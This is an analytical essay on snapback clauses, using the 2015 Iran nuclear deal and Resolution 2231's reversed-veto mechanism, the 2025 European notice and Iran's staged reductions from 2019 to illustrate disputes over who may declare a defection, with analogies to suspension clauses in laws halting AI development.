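# Snapback clauses and disputes over who may declare a defection: the Iran nuclear deal and laws that would halt AI development

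## What a snapback clause is, and the Iran deal that made the term known

States sometimes accept a limit on their own conduct only because a rival accepts one too. Two neighbours might each keep their tanks fifty kilometres back from a shared border, though neither would do it alone. Such a bargain needs a way to establish that one side has broken it, because the other side will not keep to its limit for long once its rival has stopped. But the power to declare a breach is valuable in itself, and a government can use it by mistake, in bad faith, or because it no longer wants to keep its own promise.

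A snapback clause brings back a suspended measure, or lifts a restraint, once a party declares that another has broken its commitments. The clause settles in advance who may make that declaration and what happens when they do. The term became widely known through the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the United Nations dropped its sanctions against the country under terms that allowed them to return.

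Arguments about snapback clauses depend on three terms. *Defection* is a state's breach of the restraint that others accepted on condition that it did the same. The restraints can differ. In the Iran deal, Iran held back on centrifuges and the other powers held back on sanctions. *Notice* is the formal declaration that starts a snapback, and *standing* is the legal right to give it. All three elements appear in the opening sentence of a letter that the E3 (2025), meaning France, Germany and the United Kingdom acting together on Iran, sent to the president of the UN Security Council. The three governments claimed standing by writing that each was acting individually as a participant in the deal. They alleged defection in the form of "significant non-performance" by Iran, and they gave notice by invoking the snapback. Whether a state has standing is a separate question from whether a defection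 occurred, so a state may be right that another has cheated and still have no right to give notice.

### Two kinds of clause

Some snapback clauses restore a penalty on the accused state. If Iran enriches uranium beyond the agreed level, a participant in the deal can give notice. If thirty days then pass without a settlement or a vote to keep the sanctions off, the old UN sanctions apply again. The burden falls mainly on Iran, and the accuser's own freedom of action hardly changes.

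Other clauses free the accuser from its own restraint. Suppose country A has an AI halt law, a national law that forbids or pauses AI development above a stated level. The law's suspension clause lifts the halt if A's government finds that country B has resumed development. A's laboratories may then start work again, and nothing happens to B. Supporters of a halt might want such a clause because it answers the objection that stopping alone only lets a rival pull ahead. It might also give the rival a reason to keep its own halt.

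This difference affects how far anyone should trust the accuser. A state whose accusation restores sanctions has to want to put pressure on the accused, while one whose accusation ends a halt on AI development only has to want to resume its own work, which it may have wanted long before any defection. The consequences also differ. Sanctions give the accused something to regain by returning to the agreement, whereas lifting a halt may soon leave neither side restrained.

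The Iran deal contained both kinds. The JCPOA is an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, and its paragraph 36 sets out a procedure for handling complaints before they reach the Council. A participant that was still unsatisfied after the procedure, and judged the problem serious enough, could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Council, or do both. Iran formally had the same options, but notifying the Council could only bring back sanctions on Iran itself, so its one working remedy was to stop performing.

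Iran also warned, as the Council noted in paragraph 13 of the resolution, that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. A state that gave notice in order to enforce Iran's nuclear limits therefore risked losing the limits Iran still observed.

### The UN sanctions of 2006 to 2010

The sanctions grew out of a dispute between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and reports on them. Iran ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1970. The treaty bars it from acquiring nuclear weapons and recognises its right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under a separate safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from Iran's declared sites and look for signs of undeclared ones. Enrichment is the sensitive activity because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can, with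 more work, also make weapons-grade material. They raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 to a few per cent for fuel and around 90 per cent for weapons.

The IAEA cannot impose sanctions, but its Board of Governors, made up of member states, can report a country to the UN Security Council. The Board reported Iran for breaching its safeguards agreement, as Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association recounts in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*. A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Council's decisions bind every UN member state. Its legal basis for imposing sanctions is Article 41 of the UN Charter, which lets it order measures short of armed force.

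Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's programme. Four of them, Resolutions 1737 (2006), 1747 (2007), 1803 (2008) and 1929 (2010), imposed sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The other two were 1696 (2006) and 1835 (2008). Resolution 1737 also set up what diplomats call the 1737 Committee, the Council committee that oversees the sanctions.

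*Iran* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, summarises the resolutions. Together they required Iran to suspend enrichment and barred it from heavy-water reactor work, reprocessing spent fuel (a route to plutonium) and ballistic missile activity. They also restricted arms, finance and shipping, and listed people and organisations for sanctions.

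The Congressional Research Service credits the sanctions with "evident success" in slowing Iran's nuclear programme, but adds that Iran was still getting better at producing fissile material before the deal. Iran never conceded that it had committed an offence. According to the meeting record in UN Press' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), Iran's delegate, Gholamali Khoshroo, told the Council that nobody had ever presented proof that the programme was anything but peaceful.

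### The bargain of 2015

The JCPOA's eight participants were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Diplomats often call the six countries that negotiated with Iran the P5+1, for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Germany. The participants concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Six days later, the Security Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which set the terms for ending the earlier sanctions and contained the snapback clause.

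Iran's side of the bargain consisted mostly of numerical limits and inspections, each with its own lifespan. These are the main ones in the text that the UN Security Council endorsed:

| Iran's commitment | Duration |
| --- | --- |
| Enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Hold less than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Enrich at the Natanz plant with no more than 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges | 10 years |
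| Do no enrichment at Fordow, its second enrichment site | 15 years |
| Do no reprocessing of spent fuel, apart from work on medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years |
| Let the IAEA keep watch over centrifuge rotors | 20 years |
| Let the IAEA monitor its output of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to rebuild its Arak reactor to a design that would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and to apply the Additional Protocol, an add-on to its safeguards agreement that gives inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites. According to UN Press, Samantha Power, then the US ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the deal would cut Iran's centrifuges by two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 per cent, from enough material for ten weapons to a fraction of what one would need.

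In return, Iran was to get relief from three sets of sanctions. The UN would end its own. The European Union agreed to "terminate" its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions, including those on oil imports, banking and insurance. The United States agreed to "cease the application" of a specified list of sanctions, which mostly meant that it would stop using its sanctions laws without repealing them. The United States and the EU also promised not to reimpose the sanctions they had lifted, subject to the dispute procedure, and not to add new nuclear-related ones. American sanctions over terrorism and human rights stayed in place, as Power told the Council on the day of the vote. Davenport stresses in Just Security that it also mattered a great deal to Iran that the Council close its file on the country, so that others would treat Iran as a normal member of the NPT.

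Sanctions relief would take effect only when the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out an agreed list of steps. The IAEA made that report on 16 January 2016, and the relief took effect the same day. The parties did not give the IAEA a similar role in deciding when the sanctions should return. Paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 refers only to an issue that a participant state "believes constitutes significant non-performance", a phrase the Council left undefined, and requires no finding by the IAEA.

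The clause was meant to get around the veto. Without it, the Council would have needed a new resolution to punish Iran for cheating after the sanctions were lifted, and any permanent member could have blocked one. Davenport writes in Just Security that the P5+1 addressed this worry by reversing the vote, so that the old sanctions would return unless the Council agreed to keep them off.

All the provisions of Resolution 2231, including the snapback clause, were to lapse on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless a state had used the snapback first. The Security Council would then drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. But Iran's fifteen-year limits on enrichment and stockpiles were to run from January 2016 to January 2031, more than five years beyond the expiry of the clause that enforced them. Any state that thought it might one day need the snapback had a reason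 to use it before the deadline, even if the timing was bad for diplomacy.

The clause appears under the heading "Application of Provisions of Previous Resolutions", and the resolution's operative paragraphs do not use the word "snapback". Power used it in the Council chamber on the day of adoption, and by 2025 it was standard enough for the E3 to use it in their formal notice. The drafters seem to have wanted the arrangement to stay a one-off, since in paragraph 27 the UN Security Council decided that the JCPOA's provisions should not count as precedents for any other state or for principles of international law.

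### Timeline

- **July 2015:** The eight participants conclude the JCPOA, and the Security Council endorses it in Resolution 2231.
- **8 May 2018:** The United States withdraws from the deal.
- **May 2019:** Iran begins to reduce its compliance, by the dating in the E3's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025).
- **August 2020:** The United States gives notice to the Security Council.
- **June 2025:** Israel and the United States attack Iranian nuclear facilities.
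- **28 August 2025:** France, Germany and the United Kingdom give notice.
- **27 September 2025:** The six earlier resolutions come back into force at 20:00 in New York, already 28 September in Greenwich Mean Time, according to the E3 (2025).
- **February 2026:** The United States and Israel begin a new round of strikes on Iran, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records.
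- **9 September 2026:** The IAEA's board votes to refer Iran to the Security Council, as reported by Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.
- **17 September 2026:** Russia and China veto an extension of the mandate for UN experts to monitor the sanctions, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*.
- **1 October 2026:** Governments still disagree over whether the sanctions are legally in force, as reported by Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

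## How Resolution 2231 let one state restore sanctions against a majority

The snapback clause is in paragraphs 10 to 15 of Resolution 2231. In paragraph 10, the Security Council lists the eight "JCPOA participants" and only "encourages" them to settle complaints through the deal's own dispute procedure. The next two paragraphs open with "Decides, acting under Article 41", wording the Council uses to signal that it intends to bind states.

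### From notice to sanctions in thirty days

The process starts when a "JCPOA participant State", a term that excludes the European Union, notifies the Council of an issue that it believes constitutes significant non-performance. Any member of the Council then has ten days to submit a draft resolution. If none does, the Council's president must submit one. The Council must vote within thirty days of the notification. The presidency rotates monthly, and the Republic of Korea held it in September 2025. Its draft, as Security Council Report describes it, had a single operative paragraph deciding that the old sanctions resolutions "remain terminated".

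The Council therefore votes on whether to continue the relief that Iran already has, rather than on whether to punish Iran. Under paragraph 12, if the Council does not adopt a resolution continuing that relief, all the provisions of the six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A draft that loses has the same effect as a draft that never reaches a vote, because paragraph 12 depends only on whether the Council has adopted a resolution. Craft (2020), in *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, set out this reading for the United States, and it is hard to read the words any other way. A vote can stop the sanctions from returning, but they return without one, so a Council president could not block them by keeping the draft from a vote.

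Sanctions can be kept from returning in two ways. Under paragraph 13, relief continues if the notifying state tells the Council within the thirty days that the issue has been resolved. A statement from any other state, including Iran, is not enough. Relief can also continue under the final words of paragraph 12, "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", but such a decision also needs nine votes and no veto. A permanent member that gives notice therefore controls both options, since only it can withdraw its complaint and it can veto any Council decision to continue relief.

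### Three vote counts

In *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention* (2020), Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws, who wrote a standard handbook on Council procedure, compare two draft resolutions. In the ordinary case, a member proposes to reinstate sanctions, and any permanent member can veto the proposal. Under Resolution 2231, the Council instead votes on a proposal to continue sanctions relief, so a veto ends the relief and the sanctions return. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto".

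The table shows how the rule applies to three possible votes. Its last column shows what would have happened under the ordinary procedure if all supporters of relief had voted against a draft to restore sanctions.

| Vote on the draft to keep relief | Does the draft pass? | Do sanctions return? | Would they return under the ordinary procedure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 in favour, 1 permanent member against | No, because of the veto | Yes | No, at most 1 vote for sanctions |
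| 8 in favour, no permanent member against | No, one vote short | Yes | No, at most 7 votes for sanctions |
| 9 in favour, no permanent member against | Yes | No | No, at most 6 votes for sanctions |

In the first case, one state prevails over the other fourteen Council members. France, for example, could give notice, vote against the draft and restore the sanctions without an ally. Russia and China have no matching power to keep the sanctions off, because voting against the draft would only help restore them. They would need nine votes for the draft and would have to persuade France, Britain and the United States at least to abstain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, describes the mechanism as having "reversed the burden" in this way.

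The second case, in which the draft fails because it attracts too few votes, gets less attention. Sievers and Daws point out that drafters and commentators concentrated on the permanent members. Seven members can defeat the draft by abstaining, so an abstention, which usually lets a government stay out of a dispute, here helps to restore sanctions. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) shows that the draft won only four votes in September 2025 and would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

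The same voting rules limit Germany, which could start the countdown alone by giving notice but has no permanent seat. To block the draft, it would then need a permanent member to vote against it or seven members to withhold their support.

Sievers and Daws found a precedent inside the UN. Some sanctions committees, which normally need consensus, have used a "negative consensus" under which a decision stands unless every member rejects it. Trade law has a reversed vote too. But the committees' practice is much more limited than a rule that revives six sanctions resolutions over the objections of most of the Council.

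### Why the negotiators wanted it, and why Russia and China agreed

Western governments worried about vetoes partly because Russia and China had recently blocked a series of resolutions on Syria. In May 2015 Samantha Power, the US ambassador, promised a method that "doesn't require Russian and Chinese support or a vote for snapback", in an interview quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (2015). She said the method was needed because the world had changed since the Council imposed the sanctions.

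France had a similar motive. Gérard Araud negotiated with Iran for France from 2006 to 2009 and later represented France at the UN, where he often saw compromises fail. Writing in the Atlantic Council's *Snapback* while ambassador to Washington, he called the arrangement an "inversed veto procedure" that left it to the opponents of sanctions to find a majority. He also described it as "unprecedented flexibility" from the five permanent members.

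That spring, Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told Bloomberg that "there can be no automaticity, none whatsoever", according to Sherman's *Russia Rejects Immediate Sanctions 'Snap-Back' Should Iran Break Nuclear Deal*. Russia, China and Iran also wanted to be certain that the United States could not force a snapback by itself if the Republicans won the presidency in 2016, The Moscow Times reported. But the clause as adopted let any permanent member that was a participant in the deal force a snapback alone.

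By the end of May the six powers had reached an understanding on how to restore U.N. sanctions, Western officials told Reuters, whose report Ynet carried as *Six powers agree way to restore U.N. sanctions*. In NDTV's version, one official said that the six agreed, "Russians and Chinese included", but that the Iranians still had to. A panel would first assess a suspected breach and give a non-binding opinion. The final deal kept this panel as the three-member Advisory Board.

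Churkin's speech after the 20 July vote is the best contemporary evidence of what Russia thought it had gained. He said the deal contained a "reliable filter" that would send every dispute to the Joint Commission, where all the participants would consider it together (UN Security Council, *7488th meeting*, 2015). He added that Russia had taken special care to protect the Council's prerogatives and the role of its elected members. On this view, Russia could tolerate the automatic return of sanctions because a complaint would have to pass through a group that included Russia before it reached the Council. The Chinese delegate, Liu Jieyi, spoke of resolving differences with mutual respect and did not discuss the return of sanctions.

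The Joint Commission was a weaker filter than Churkin made it sound, because it could delay a dissatisfied state but could not stop it from going to the Council. Power described the same clause that morning as a process that the United States or any other participant could "trigger".

Ten years later, with the sanctions back, the men who had negotiated the clause blamed each other for it. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that it came out of direct talks between his Iranian counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and the US secretary of state, John Kerry. He said Iran accepted it because it was sure that it would never break the deal (Iran Watch, *Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov's remarks and answers to media questions*, 2025). In a later interview, he called the wording a legal "trap" that had surprised Russia, but said that Moscow had "no grounds to object" once Iran had agreed (Asharq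 Al-Awsat, *Lavrov*). TASS quotes him as saying that the other negotiators had "merely observed" the final stage.

Zarif says that the clause replaced something worse. He said that Lavrov and the French had proposed "a very bad plan" for the old resolutions, according to Iran International's *Russia seeks to keep Iran at odds with the world* (2025). In his account, reported in The New Region's *Former Iranian FM accuses Russia of sabotaging nuclear deal* (2025), the Council would have suspended the sanctions for six months at a time, and any two of its members could have called a vote to end the deal. Zarif says that he protested to Kerry, who replied that the idea was Lavrov's.

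Both men had a stake in their accounts. Lavrov was explaining why Russia had voted for a rule it now denounced, and Zarif was answering Iranian hardliners who had long attacked him for accepting it. Reuters reported in May 2015 that the six powers had agreed on a mechanism but still had to persuade Iran, which suggests that Russia was more than a bystander. Both accounts could be partly true if Kerry and Zarif settled the final wording in July. But Russia still voted for Resolution 2231 when it could have vetoed it. The ten-year limit on the clause and the paragraph denying that the deal set any precedent probably made that vote easier, although this is an inference from the text that no negotiator's account confirms.

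Zarif also claimed that the final design stopped any one country from using its veto to block or extend sanctions. He was right that no country could veto their return, but a permanent member could still restore them by vetoing a resolution to keep them lifted.

### What the text leaves open

Paragraphs 10 to 15 do not require the notifying state's belief to be correct, or even reasonable. The Council did not say how large a breach must be, although the deal contained many numerical limits it could have used. In principle, a state could have given notice because Iran held 301 kg of low-enriched uranium, one kilogram above its limit. The Council expressed only an "intention" to take into account the views of the states involved and any opinion from the Advisory Board.

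The Council also named nobody to judge whether a notice is valid. Its president must act on a "notification" and so has to decide in practice whether a letter counts as one, but the resolution gives the president no express power to reject it. The Council did not assign the question to the UN Secretary-General, the IAEA or a court either. Members therefore have no agreed way to settle a dispute over whether the thirty days have begun.

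The United States and Russia later filled these gaps in opposite ways. For the United States, Craft argued that a state on the list of participants had only to notify the Council of its belief, and that requiring anything more would add "silent conditions" to the text. For Russia, Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, argued that paragraph 11 "does not exist in isolation" from the dispute procedure, and that a letter sent before a state has completed the procedure does not count as a notification. The texts give both arguments some support. Paragraph 10 only encourages states to use the procedure, but under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, a notice should describe the state's "good-faith efforts" to exhaust it.

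The vagueness helped the side that wanted a dependable threat. With a precise threshold, Iran would have known how far it could go, and if a judge had to rule on violations, Iran's friends could have tried to control the judge or delay the ruling. The drawback was that a valid notice and an abusive one would read much the same.

### A penalty with one size

Paragraph 12 revives "all of the provisions" of the six resolutions. The demand to suspend enrichment returns, so activity that the JCPOA expressly allowed at Natanz becomes a violation again. Snapback also restored two sets of restrictions that had expired by 2025. Resolution 2231 had kept an arms embargo for five years and restrictions on ballistic missile transfers for eight, as Davenport explains in Just Security. Snapback ended the special channel through which Iran could buy nuclear-related goods with the Council's approval. Davenport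 concludes that many of the deal's provisions then become impossible to carry out.

Even after sanctions return, paragraphs 21 and 24 allow states to help rebuild the Arak reactor, convert part of Fordow to making stable isotopes and take Iran's surplus enriched uranium out of the country. Companies also get limited protection. Under paragraph 14, the returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed beforehand, provided that the work is consistent with the JCPOA, Resolution 2231 and "the previous resolutions", which are the ones being restored. A firm that agreed in 2022 to sell Iran tanks, when the embargo had expired, would apparently fail the last test. Paragraph 15 protects past business from retroactive penalties, and paragraph 28 allows a person or company newly under sanctions to pay what it owes on an older contract. In paragraph 29, however, the Council urges states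 to make sure that Iran cannot claim compensation for deals that the sanctions prevented.

The snapback clause may be too blunt for small breaches. New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, who chaired the UN Security Council's meeting in July 2015, warned the Council that "small missteps and misunderstandings" should not derail the deal. But the clause makes no separate provision for minor breaches. Sanctions can return in part only if the Council "decides otherwise", which takes nine votes and no veto, and the clause was designed to work without that kind of agreement.

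The reply is that size deters. Araud wrote that the mechanism would maintain Iran's "strong incentives not to violate the agreement". But deterrence also depends on how likely the accusers are to act. Suppose that full sanctions would cost a government 100 units, and that its accusers would impose them for a small breach one time in fifty. The expected cost of cheating a little is 2. A penalty of 10 units that they would impose half the time has an expected cost of 5. (The numbers are invented, but they show how a smaller penalty can deter more if people are willing to use it.)

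The record mostly supports the critics on small breaches. The French nuclear specialist Benjamin Hautecouverture told The National (2025) that Iran had been in breach since at least May 2019 and that the Europeans could have used the snapback earlier. They waited until August 2025, when by their own count Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. They delayed partly because the United States had left the deal first, they hoped to save what remained, and the United States and Iran were negotiating a return to it in 2021 and 2022. Still, a government that wants to save an agreement will hesitate to use a remedy that ends it, and the other side knows this.

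Deterrence may have worked better before 2018. Davenport notes that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew. That fits Araud's argument, but it fits equally well if Iran was content with the deal. Most of the trade that the deal allowed disappeared after Washington reimposed its own sanctions, and Davenport expected the return of UN sanctions in 2025 to have "little economic impact". The list of UN measures was as long as ever, but a penalty deters only while the accused still has what it would take away, and Iran had much less left to lose.

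The all-or-nothing rule also applied only at the UN, so a smaller response was possible elsewhere. In October 2023 European governments cited Iran's non-compliance and kept national sanctions that the deal had scheduled them to lift. This came close to using the deal's other remedy, which was to drop some of their own commitments. It came more than four years after the first breaches and began an argument about who was in default, with Russia calling it a violation by the Europeans.

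### The end date

The Council set the clause to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the JCPOA's "Adoption Day", which came ninety days after the resolution. Because a snapback takes thirty days, a state that wanted sanctions back before then had to give notice by about 17 September. If it first had to complete all 35 days of the dispute procedure, it needed to start by mid-August. The Carnegie Endowment lists the approaching deadline first among its reasons for the timing of the European notice.

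Paragraph 9 made that choice more consequential, because the lapse in October 2025 does not happen if the old resolutions have returned. A state could therefore obtain sanctions with no end date by acting just before the deadline, but could no longer use the clause after it. Polyanskiy objected, correctly, that the text of Resolution 2231 contains no means of lifting the sanctions a second time. Lifting them takes a new resolution, and the veto again works in the usual way, so France, Britain or the United States can each block that resolution and keep the sanctions in place indefinitely.

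A fixed end date favors the accused state. If closing Iran's file had depended on satisfying its accusers, it might never have closed. But the negotiators could have combined a date with a finding by the IAEA. They had set an earlier stage of the deal, "Transition Day", to begin after eight years or once the IAEA found that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, whichever came first. If they had made the snapback last until ten years had passed *and* the IAEA had reached that finding, the Europeans would have faced no deadline in October 2025, but Iran would have had to accept a threat that might last for decades. François Delattre of France told the Council in 2015 that it must be ready to reinstate sanctions "over the next 15 years", yet for the last five of those years the Council would have had only its ordinary procedure, under which Russia and China could veto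 sanctions.

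## Suspending one's own promises: Iran's reductions from 2019

Iran had nothing to gain from taking a complaint to the Security Council, so in May 2019 it used the deal's other remedy. It announced that others had broken the agreement and began to drop its nuclear limits one at a time. This is the part of the Iran case closest in form to the suspension clause of an AI halt law.

Iran's case was easier to judge than an AI case is likely to be, because nobody disputed the event Iran complained about. The United States had publicly announced that it was leaving the deal and restoring its sanctions. Even so, the remaining participants never agreed on whether Iran was free to suspend its own commitments.

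### The release provisions

In the JCPOA text that the UN Security Council endorsed, paragraph 26 contains the American and European promises not to reimpose sanctions. It ends by recording that Iran "has stated that it will treat" the return of those sanctions, or new nuclear-related ones, as grounds to cease performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 37 has a similar sentence about the UN sanctions. The drafting is odd because all the participants approved a text that records Iran's position without saying that they accepted it.

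Under paragraph 36, any participant can take a complaint to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers may then have another 15 days, and either side can ask the Advisory Board for an opinion, alongside the ministers' review or instead of it. The Commission gets up to five more days to consider that opinion. If the complaining state is still unsatisfied and "deems" the issue significant non-performance, it may then stop performing its commitments, again "in whole or in part".

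Under the deal, the complaining state judges both whether a problem is serious and whether it has been fixed. The deal does not limit how far that state may reduce its compliance, require the response to match the breach, or oblige the state to resume compliance once the other side has made amends. The Carnegie Endowment listed Iran's "in whole or in part" statement among the deal's weaknesses in 2015.

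Iran also faced a practical problem that no drafting could have removed. It could not keep to the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit for France while exceeding it for the United States. If it stopped observing a limit because one participant had defected, all the others lost the benefit of that limit too.

### A year of waiting

President Donald Trump, who had refused in 2017 to give Congress a periodic certification about the deal, withdrew the United States from it on 8 May 2018. The next day, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* (Amano, 2018) confirmed that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. Iran continued to implement them for another year.

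During that year the Europeans tried to keep some trade with Iran going. The main obstacle was American secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for doing business there. According to Iran Watch's *The Step-by-Step Unravelling of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, the European Union updated a law that forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions, but dozens of companies still left Iran or dropped plans to go there. In January 2019 the Europeans set up INSTEX, a company to handle trade with Iran.

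Whether this amounted to keeping the bargain depends on what the Europeans had promised. The E3 said in January 2020 that they had lifted all the sanctions the deal required and had "worked tirelessly" to support legitimate trade. Iran said that they owed it the economic results as well. It could cite a July 2018 ministerial meeting at which, by its account, the remaining participants made eleven further commitments to offset the American withdrawal. The JCPOA partly supports each side. The specific duties it gives the Europeans mostly concern lifting sanctions, but in paragraph 33 the participants also undertook to agree on steps to "ensure Iran's access" to trade, technology, finance and energy. Governments can lift their own sanctions, but they have much less power over banks that fear losing their American business.

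### From 3.67 per cent to 60

Iran announced its first reduction on 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the American withdrawal. In *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), Iran's Supreme National Security Council cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal and declared that Iran would no longer observe its limits on stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. It gave the other participants sixty days to meet their obligations, especially in banking and oil. If they failed, Iran would also drop its limit on enrichment levels and stop work on modernising the Arak reactor. The council promised to resume the suspended commitments "whenever our demands are met".

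The Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019) judged that exceeding the two stock limits would violate the deal but pose no near-term proliferation risk. Iran crossed the uranium limit almost eight weeks after announcing that it no longer felt bound by it. On 1 July the IAEA measured 205.0 kg of uranium, about 1 per cent over the limit of 202.8 kg, which is the amount of uranium in 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride.

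Iran took more steps roughly every sixty days. IAEA inspectors confirmed the higher enrichment level in a second July report, IAEA (2019). The dates in the table come from the IAEA, The Iran Primer's chronology, The Daily Star's *Unravelling of the Iran nuclear deal*, and European statements.

| Date | What Iran did | Limit in the JCPOA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 July 2019 | Exceeded its stockpile limit | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent |
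| 8 July 2019 | Enriched to about 4.5 per cent | 3.67 per cent |
| September 2019 | Began enriching with advanced centrifuges | Research only, without accumulating enriched uranium |
| 7 November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | No enrichment at Fordow |
| 5 January 2020 | Announced that it would observe no limit on centrifuge numbers | 5,060 IR-1 machines at Natanz |
| 4 January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow | 3.67 per cent, and none at Fordow |
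| 23 February 2021 | Stopped implementing all its nuclear commitments under the deal | Monitoring of most activities for 15 to 25 years |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent | 3.67 per cent |

The last three steps were far more serious than the first five. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. Enrichment removes the other atoms, leaving a total of about 27 for each atom of uranium-235 at 3.67 per cent, 5 at 20 per cent and fewer than 2 at 60 per cent. A plant that has reached 60 per cent has therefore already removed nearly all the material it must remove to get from natural uranium to the 90 per cent used in weapons. The E3 (2021) said that enriching to 20 per cent had "no credible civil justification" and "further hollows out the Agreement".

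### Whether Iran had the right to stop

Iran made two arguments. Under paragraph 26, it said, the return of American sanctions was enough by itself.

In a letter that the UN (2025) circulated, Iran argued that it could have stopped complying immediately but had held back in good faith. It also argued that it had completed the dispute procedure in paragraph 36, which it had started on 10 May 2018.

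Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) set out the chronology in a letter of 27 August 2025, the day before the European notice, and attached a letter that Zarif wrote as foreign minister in January 2020. Iran complained in writing two days after the American withdrawal. The Joint Commission met on 25 May 2018 and the foreign ministers met on 6 July. In November, the day after American sanctions returned in full, Iran wrote that it had started the procedure in May but had so far refrained from using the remedy.

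The E3 rejected all of this. In January 2020, when they opened the dispute procedure against Iran, they stated that Iran had "never triggered" it and had "no legal grounds" to stop implementing the deal. *Iran nuclear* (2025), their letter of 8 August, states that Iran first used the procedure in July 2020, more than a year after its reductions began, and that the participants had never recognised any earlier use.

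The record supports Iran more than the word "never" suggests. Zarif's letter quotes the chair's statement that the May 2018 meeting took place at Iran's request, and a joint statement that the ministers met in July to review "unresolved issues" arising from the American withdrawal. The ministers met 57 days after the complaint, longer than the 35 days the procedure allows. Paragraph 36 does not require the other participants to recognise a complaint, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, pointed out that the Europeans' own complaint would not meet such a requirement.

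But neither of the statements that Zarif quotes mentions paragraph 36. The EU's foreign policy chief, who coordinated the Joint Commission, acknowledged the European complaint of January 2020 in writing, and Zarif protested that Iran's complaint had never received such an acknowledgement. The other participants were probably content to meet and discuss the crisis without conceding that the paragraph's time limits had started to run. A one-line acknowledgement from the coordinator in May 2018 would have settled whether Iran had triggered the procedure.

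The E3 did not address paragraph 26 in either document. They could have replied that the paragraph only records what Iran said it would do. They could also have argued that the JCPOA is a political agreement, so legal principles such as reciprocity do not apply to it. Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, doubts this, because the participants committed themselves to act in good faith and exchanged one set of promises for another. This argument would also have weakened the Europeans' own position, because if the deal created no legal duties, Iran needed no legal grounds to leave it.

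It is harder to say whether one state's decision to suspend its commitments can justify another state in doing the same. Iran called the European complaint "remedy against remedy" and argued that nobody could use paragraph 36 against steps that Iran had taken under paragraph 36. Without some such rule, the right to stop performing is of little use, because any state that uses it can be accused of a fresh breach. But Iran's version gives too much power to whichever state complains first. Iran alone decided whether its complaint had been resolved to its satisfaction, so by staying dissatisfied it could have blocked every European complaint indefinitely, whether it was enriching to 4.5 per cent or to 60. The negotiators did not provide for this problem, and a limit on the size of the permitted response would have helped.

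### Did the smaller steps keep the deal alive?

For about eighteen months they probably did. The usual measure was breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put it at two to three months before the deal and about twelve months under it, and judged after the fifth step that Iran had not shortened it significantly. Inspections also continued. *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium* (Davenport, 2020) reported that summer that Iran was still abiding by the deal's monitoring arrangements while its stockpile grew. In *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* (Borrell, 2020), the EU coordinator said that all remaining participants wanted to preserve the agreement and had accepted more time to settle the dispute.

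If Iran had left the deal completely in May 2018, the remaining parties would have had much less to preserve. They also had a reason to keep negotiating because Iran announced its reductions in advance and offered to reverse them.

The steps did not, however, get Iran what it wanted. They put pressure on the governments that had stayed in the deal, while the sanctions that mattered most were American. Crisis Group had argued in May 2019 that the remaining participants needed to find Iran a meaningful economic incentive, but they did not find one large enough. The sixty-day deadlines also worked against Iran, because each time one passed, it had to escalate or admit that the deadline meant little. By January 2020 Zarif was describing the fifth step as the final one. To apply more pressure after that, Iran had to do things that looked much more like preparing to build a weapon.

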